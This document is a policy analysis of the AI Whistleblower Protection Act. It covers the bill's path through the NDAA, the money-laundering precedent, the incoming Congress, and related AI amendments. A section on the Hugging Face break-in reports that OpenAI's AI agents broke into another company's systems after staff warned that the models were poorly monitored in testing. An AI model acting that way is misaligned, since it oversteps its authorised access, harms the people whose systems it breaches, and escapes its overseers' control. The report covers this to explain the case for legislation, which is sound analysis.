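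| Include it in the negotiated text | Wicker, Reed, Rogers and Smith | No agreement announced |
| Clear it with the labour committees | Cassidy, Sanders, Walberg and Scott | None has publicly agreed |
| Pass the final text | Both chambers, then the president | Depends on the steps above |

Sayidali and colleagues said the NDAA gave the proposal "its best chance of reaching a vote". Adding it to the NDAA would save supporters from having to find floor time for a small bill, but the proposal would still have to get past the committees where S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 are stuck. That might even be harder in one respect. Sanders and Scott can't stop Cassidy and Walberg from holding a markup of the bill, but they could refuse to clear it for the NDAA, although neither seems likely to do so.

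Clearing the bill would take less work from Cassidy and Walberg than a markup would. They could tell the negotiators that they don't object, without scheduling a meeting or persuading their members to vote for anything. If other priorities are why neither has moved the bill, they might readily agree. The lighter workload would not help much, though, if Walberg dislikes giving workers a new right to sue.

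Party leaders can overrule a committee's objection, but they would need a reason to use their influence on this provision. They would also have to consider the precedent it would set for other committee chairs who want to keep provisions out of the bill. No party leader has publicly asked for the whistleblower language.

Grassley and Coons have some bargaining power in the Senate because Cassidy and Sanders also need other senators' cooperation on their own amendments to the defence bill. Cassidy filed at least four on 24 June, including one with Coons and Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Sanders filed two. If any of Cassidy's amendments fall under the Judiciary Committee, he might need Grassley's clearance. There is no evidence that the senators have made a deal, but members often make such deals while negotiating the defence bill.

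Grassley's record on the previous defence bill also shows that it helps when a provision falls under the sponsor's own committee. Besides the four law enforcement bills from Judiciary, the fiscal 2026 law gave state and local police new powers to deal with threatening drones. According to Grassley's office, this provision came from a bill he had written with Gary Peters, and Judiciary held two hearings on drones that year. Grassley could clear Judiciary's part of such a provision himself, but he can't do that for a whistleblower law under HELP's jurisdiction.

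### The money laundering precedent

Congress has put private-sector whistleblower protection in a defence bill before. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, part of the fiscal 2021 NDAA, protected people who report that a company has broken anti-money-laundering laws. It also increased the rewards they could receive from the Treasury Department, which had been capped at $150,000.

The remedies in that law are very similar to those in the AI bill. Congress accepted them as a small part of a large rewrite of financial crime law.

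| | Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where a worker complains | The Labor Department, then federal court if there is no decision within 180 days | Same |
| Back pay | Double, with interest | Same |
| Forced arbitration before a dispute | Barred | Same |
| Rewards | Up to 30 percent of the penalties collected, in large cases | None |
| Notable gap | No new retaliation protection for workers at insured banks and credit unions | Probably no protection for unpaid outside testers |
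| Committee leaders' support | The chair and senior Democrat of Senate Banking proposed the package | None known |

The last row shows the biggest difference. In 2020 Mike Crapo, the Idaho Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and Sherrod Brown of Ohio, its senior Democrat, filed the money laundering package as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill. The Senate passed its bill without the amendment, but the House had included a related package in its version, and negotiators put a combined text in the final law. An amendment can therefore get into the NDAA even if the Senate never takes it up, but this one had the support of the committee leaders who would have been asked to clear it, and the House had voted for a related package.

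The subject was also an easier fit for the defence bill. Congress had worked for years to stop criminals and hostile governments from hiding money behind anonymous companies, and the whistleblower section was part of that effort. Because the section amended the Treasury's existing reward programme, it belonged with the financial committees, even though the Labor Department would handle retaliation complaints. The AI proposal is a new employment law, so the labour committees have a much stronger claim to it.

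President Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 defence bill for reasons unrelated to whistleblowers. Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, two days before the session ended. A standalone whistleblower bill would almost certainly have failed if he had vetoed it that late, because leaders would have had little reason to bring members back to override the veto.

The money laundering law also shows the risk of passing whistleblower provisions quickly as part of a larger bill. It set a maximum reward but no minimum, so the Treasury could pay a whistleblower almost nothing, and it created no dedicated fund for rewards. Whistleblower lawyers complained that few people would risk their careers on those terms. The law's retaliation section also excluded workers at insured banks and credit unions, although they are the people most likely to see money laundering. Those workers had to rely on older, weaker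 protections.

Grassley and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, sponsored a bill to improve the rewards. Congress passed the changes in December 2022 as part of a government spending law. The changes set a minimum reward of 10 percent, created a fund to pay rewards and extended coverage to violations of economic sanctions. They did not end the exclusion for banks and credit unions.

The AI proposal offers no rewards, so it can't repeat that mistake. But advocates want other changes, including a ban on silencing agreements, and they would have to decide whether to accept the current text and ask for those later. The 2022 repair suggests they should. Grassley got the most important changes within two years, and it is usually easier to amend an existing law than to find another must-pass bill for a new one. But Congress may never fix everything, as the workers left out in 2020 show.

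### A narrower version

Supporters could reduce the labour committees' role by writing the provision as a change to defence contracting law. Grassley and Peters' contractor whistleblower bill is a useful model. Its first substantive section amends the law protecting defence contractors' employees from retaliation, a subject the Armed Services Committees handle. John Thune asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 21 May 2026, and no senator objected, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026).

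That law already protects reports of "substantial and specific" dangers. Congress could clarify that these include dangers from an AI model built by a company with a Pentagon contract, even if the company doesn't sell that model to the military. Several of the largest AI developers have had such contracts. The four labour committee leaders would have less reason to claim a say, and Slotkin, who sits on Senate Armed Services, could argue for the change there.

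This version would not cover anyone at companies without defence contracts, including many start-ups and most businesses that only use AI. An employer could also escape coverage by giving up its contracts, though few would do that just to avoid a whistleblower rule. Advocates would get much less than amendment 6115 offers, but it might be the most they could get in a defence bill if Walberg or Cassidy refused to clear the full text.

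Congress could also keep only the bill's protection for workers who report security lapses. Members worried about China would probably welcome this, and the connection to defence is obvious. However, it would not protect workers who report models that are dangerous even if never stolen, and protecting those workers is the bill's main purpose. The narrower bill would still be an employment law unless Congress limited it to contractors.

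### The other AI amendments

The whistleblower amendment is one of at least two AI safety proposals that senators want to add to the defence bill. On 13 July Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who signed the espionage letter with Grassley, filed amendment 6561. It would let companies share information about serious AI security risks without breaking antitrust law, according to the Congressional Record (2026). These risks include AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, escapes its developer's control or improves itself in dangerous ways.

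The amendment would also let competing companies agree to delay or limit an AI system to reduce such risks, if they first notified the attorney general in writing. Companies that were sued would have to prove they had acted in good faith, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was really meant to reduce competition.

The two proposals would work well together. Under the Schiff and Banks amendment, the public could not obtain the companies' notices through freedom of information requests, so the attorney general would depend heavily on the companies' own account of why they had agreed to hold back a product. An employee who knew the real purpose was to protect profits could report an antitrust violation, and the whistleblower amendment would protect them for doing so.

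The Schiff and Banks amendment, number 6561, would probably have an easier time in the final negotiations than the whistleblower amendment. It would give AI companies something, while the whistleblower amendment would expose them to lawsuits. Amendment 6561 also concerns antitrust law, so Grassley's Judiciary Committee would normally be asked to clear it in the Senate. It had no procedural advantage when senators filed it, because the Senate ordered both amendments to lie on the table.

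Two AI amendments could help each other if negotiators decided to add an AI section to the defence bill. They could also compete, because negotiators who wanted to show some progress on AI safety could include the proposal companies like and leave out the one companies dislike.

### Would another push for preemption help?

Republican leaders failed to get preemption of state AI laws into the fiscal 2026 defence bill, but they could try again with this one. The same clearance custom would make that difficult. Preemption falls mainly under the commerce committees, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, would be very unlikely to clear it without strong federal rules in return. Supporters of preemption would need party leaders to overrule her or offer her a deal.

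The whistleblower amendment's best chance is a deal on an AI package. If leaders had to negotiate one with Democrats, they could include whistleblower protection without giving up much, and could tell Cassidy and Walberg that the package depended on it. That might be the only way to get leaders to press the labour committees.

But hoping for this trade would be risky for supporters. Whistleblower groups have already rejected it, and Hawley would probably fight the package. The Big Four also have to protect the rest of the defence bill. If preemption threatened to lose them votes, they might drop every disputed AI provision, and the whistleblower language could be dropped too, even though few people had objected to it.

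The amendment's main advantage is that it is small and has few public opponents. A new fight over preemption would draw the attention of companies and party leaders to everything in the bill about AI, with only days left to reach agreement. Grassley and Coons would probably do better to ask the labour committees' leaders quietly for clearance, and to have the narrower contractor version ready in case one of them refused.

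## What would the bill face in the Congress that begins in January 2027?

If the defence bill passes without Grassley and Coons's amendment, the whistleblower proposal will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, so both committees that have held the bill will have new chairs. But two of the bill's Senate sponsors are leaving, and a Republican president could still veto it.

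### What carries over and what starts again

A reintroduced bill would need a new number, referral and cosponsors, but the sponsors would lose little other progress. The bill would still be about employment, so it would probably go back to the same two committees.

The sponsors can reuse and improve their text before they reintroduce it, when changes are easiest because nobody has to vote on them. For instance, they could adopt the advocates' simpler danger standard, though adopting all twelve of the advocates' changes might lose Republican sponsors.

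The 22 groups that endorsed the bill in June 2025 could endorse it again, but they would need a new letter because they wrote the old one to Bill Cassidy, who will no longer be in the Senate.

### The election results

Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 (Stanton, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*, 2026). They also gained at least 40 seats in the House and will have a majority of at least 250 seats, based on the races called by 10 November (K&L Gates, *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, 2026).

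This makes the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate easier to reach. If every Democrat supported the bill, it would need four Republicans, and two, Grassley and Josh Hawley, already sponsor it. The Senate will probably keep the 60-vote threshold, because Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to change the rules on blocking bills, lost the Democratic leadership race to Chuck Schumer, 38 to 12.

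House Democrats could pass the bill alone under ordinary rules, but they would need about 40 Republican votes to reach the two thirds required under suspension of the rules.

President Trump has no known position on the bill and will be in office until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and those 40 or so House Republicans. That is a lot to expect for a bill few Republicans have sponsored, so supporters need a text he will not veto.

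Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar both won governor's races in November and will leave the Senate. Tennessee's governor fills vacant Senate seats, so either Blackburn or the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, will choose her replacement, depending on when she resigns. The replacement will serve until the November 2028 election. No successor had been named as of 6 November, and Minnesota faced a similar vacancy (Skinner, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*).

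Blackburn is the more serious loss. The sponsors can probably find another Democrat to replace Klobuchar, but without Blackburn the bill would have only two Republican sponsors in the Senate. Her successor might sign on, but none of the possible replacements Skinner discusses is known to have taken a position on the bill.

Grassley, Hawley, Brian Schatz and Elissa Slotkin were not up for election this year. Chris Coons was, but Delaware is safely Democratic, so he should return too. In the House, Jay Obernolte kept his seat, according to VoteWiser's *Republican Jay Obernolte wins reelection to U.S. House*. He will be in the minority, so it would make sense for Ted Lieu, a Democrat, to lead the House version.

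Schatz's promotion to majority whip, the second-ranking Democratic position in the Senate, is probably the best news for the bill's sponsors. His job will include counting votes for the leadership. He can't schedule the bill, but he will work closely with Schumer, who can. Tammy Baldwin, who belongs to Grassley's whistleblower caucus and sits on the HELP Committee, will also keep a leadership post.

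### The new committee leaders

Cassidy lost his Republican primary in May 2026, according to CBS News' *Letlow, Fleming advance to runoff in Louisiana GOP Senate primary*. He no longer has a primary to worry about, and he can still release the bill from HELP or clear it for the defence bill before he leaves in January, but there is no sign that he plans to do either.

Bernie Sanders is set to take over HELP. The table shows the likely changes on the committees that matter most to the bill. Entries marked "by seniority" are inferred from who leads the Democrats on that committee now.

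| Committee | Why it matters | Chair now | Likely chair from January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate HELP | Holds S. 1792 | Bill Cassidy | Bernie Sanders, who is already announcing plans |
| House Education and Workforce | Holds H.R. 3460 | Tim Walberg | Bobby Scott, by seniority; not settled |
| Senate Judiciary | Would handle a version based on trade secrets law | Chuck Grassley | Sheldon Whitehouse is seeking the post; not settled |
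| House Judiciary | Could claim a role if the bill added criminal penalties | Jim Jordan | Jamie Raskin; not settled |
| Senate Commerce | Handles broad AI laws | Ted Cruz | Maria Cantwell, by seniority; not settled |
| House Energy and Commerce | Handles broad AI laws | Brett Guthrie | Frank Pallone, by seniority; not settled |

Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, wants to succeed the retiring Dick Durbin as the senior Democrat on Judiciary, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. The law firm says seniority usually matters most in choosing Senate chairs, but party rules and internal votes also count. K&L Gates expected members to spend about ten weeks after the election settling House and Senate posts, so some may still be open when Congress convenes.

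The senior Republican on HELP matters too, because a bill needs Republican votes and the sponsors would like to pass it by unanimous consent. *Republican leadership of Senate health panel in doubt* (Lim, 2026) reported that it was unclear in October who would replace Cassidy in that role. Hawley would be ideal for the sponsors, but other Republicans on the committee have more seniority.

Grassley will lose the Judiciary chairmanship, which has given him some bargaining power with other committees. He could become the committee's senior Republican, but a Democrat would decide which bills it takes up. If he wanted to redraft the bill as an amendment to trade secrets law, he would have to persuade the new chair.

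### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of 2026 have made members more interested in regulating AI, but only some have connected those events to whistleblowers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Sayidali and colleagues argued that an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told a government body might not be protected under current law, but would be under the bill.

Something similar may have happened inside OpenAI. In their October letter to the company, the twenty House Democrats said two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Constantin reports that the lawmakers, citing The New York Times, said executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter about the incident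 in August.

The two employees' warnings make the break-in a better argument for the bill than it first seemed. Under the bill, they could have gone to Congress or a regulator after executives dismissed their concerns. They would still have needed to reasonably believe that the poor monitoring created a "substantial and specific" danger, and a general complaint about rushed tests might not have been specific enough. There is no report that OpenAI punished either employee.

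### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The dismissals relate more directly to whistleblowing. Constantin reports that OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group.

*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information when it fired three safety researchers, who said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), one of them, Korbak, was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, but he said that talking to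 METR was his job.

The House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". They asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. Constantin doesn't report that the letter urged Congress to pass the whistleblower bill, so it is better evidence of concern about the firings than of support for the bill.

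### Would the bill have protected the researchers?

The bill would probably not have protected their contacts with METR or Redwood Research alone, because both are private organisations and the bill's list of recipients does not include such organisations. If OpenAI had hired an evaluator to investigate a problem, an employee might argue that the evaluator counted as someone inside the company with authority to investigate it. That argument would be weak, especially for private Signal messages.

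The researchers would have a stronger case if they had also raised their concerns with their managers. The bill would protect those internal reports if the concerns involved a breach of federal law or a serious enough danger. The case would then depend largely on whether OpenAI would have fired them over the messages anyway.

Nobody outside the dispute can tell how that would turn out, because the contents of the messages and any internal reports are not public. The bill would at least give the researchers a legal way to test OpenAI's explanation.

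Congress could close the gap by adding approved outside evaluators to the list of people who can receive reports. This would be a smaller change than protecting disclosures to the public, because Congress could require evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential. Unlike the current text, it would also address the dismissals directly.

The bill would do less to reduce companies' secrecy toward the public. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone now decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Under the bill, employees could tell Congress more, but the public would still depend on members or officials to release that information.

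### What could push the bill aside

The White House has given members of Congress a reason to wait. AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

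Members who would rather not legislate can now ask for time to see whether the commitments work. But an auditor can miss problems that employees know about, and neither deadline protects employees from being fired. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the OpenAI dismissals exposed the risks of this approach. Koch helped write the advocates' proposed changes to the bill, so he already supported it, but others could make the same point at a hearing.

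Companies are also asking for laws on other parts of AI safety. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Stanciuc did not list whistleblower protection among the requests. OpenAI has also endorsed the FRONTIER Act (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), which would require outside audits but has no whistleblower section.

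Some Democrats want to go much further. On 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, and he plans to reintroduce his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in January. The bill would pause advanced AI development and ban systems far more capable than people. It has not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026).

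Sanders's campaign could make the whistleblower bill look moderate, which might help it with Republicans, but the campaign could also use up the time and attention he has for AI. His ban would probably go back to Commerce, where someone else would have to schedule it. He can mark up the whistleblower bill in his own committee, which makes it one of the few AI bills he could advance himself if he wants an early result. He has not publicly promised to do so.

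HELP will probably take up health care first. According to Campbell's *Sanders* (2026), the committee's priority will be "Medicare for All", Sanders's plan for universal government health insurance. Sanders also wants to restore the health insurance subsidies that Congress let lapse (Robinson, *Vermont’s Sen. Bernie Sanders poised to get back powerful committee chair*, 2026). But he plans to take a "hard look" at how AI and robotics affect people's well-being (News From The States, *US Sen. Bernie Sanders vows to revive 'Medicare for All' debate*, 2026), and a hearing on that subject could easily include AI workers who fear retaliation. Under its current rules, HELP could also subpoena a company by majority vote, according to Jenner & Block.

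Other Democrats have not made AI workers a priority either. Jenner & Block identified four early themes shared by House and Senate Democrats: oversight, costs, health care and the Iran war. The bill fits the oversight theme, and Robert Garcia, who is likely to chair House Oversight, worked on the contractor whistleblower bill. But his committee would investigate companies, and the AI whistleblower bill would still have to go through the labour committees.

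Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported in November that Senate Democrats were also debating how to put limits on AI quickly. The proposed select committee could hold hearings on retaliation, but leaders might tell sponsors of smaller AI bills to wait for its recommendations. Van Hollen instead proposed a joint House and Senate committee and mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He wanted to move bipartisan AI bills at the same time, which would suit the whistleblower bill better, but he lost the leadership race.

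### Which changes help the bill on its own?

The changes at the two labour committees would most improve the bill's chances of passing on its own. Sanders and Scott both favour stronger rights for workers, and either could schedule a markup without waiting for agreement on the rest of AI policy. With Schatz in the leadership, the sponsors would also have someone to press for floor time once a committee approved the bill.

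Cantwell's likely return as Commerce chair and OpenAI's support for mandatory audits would matter mainly for a larger AI law. Democrats will have more say over the terms of such a law, but Blackburn's departure removes the whistleblower bill sponsor who was negotiating with the White House over preemption. A larger law would still need Republican votes in the Senate and, in practice, Trump's acceptance, so it could take much longer to pass than the whistleblower bill.

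The election would help less with the annual defence bill, because the senior Republican on either labour committee could still refuse to clear the provision, just as Cassidy or Walberg can now.

The bill's new supporters could also make it harder to pass. If Sanders added large fines or tied the bill to his ban, Republican senators would have more reason to object to unanimous consent, and Trump more reason to veto it. The sponsors could reduce that risk by asking Grassley to reintroduce the bill, with Coons or Schatz as his main cosponsor, and asking Sanders to mark it up with few changes.
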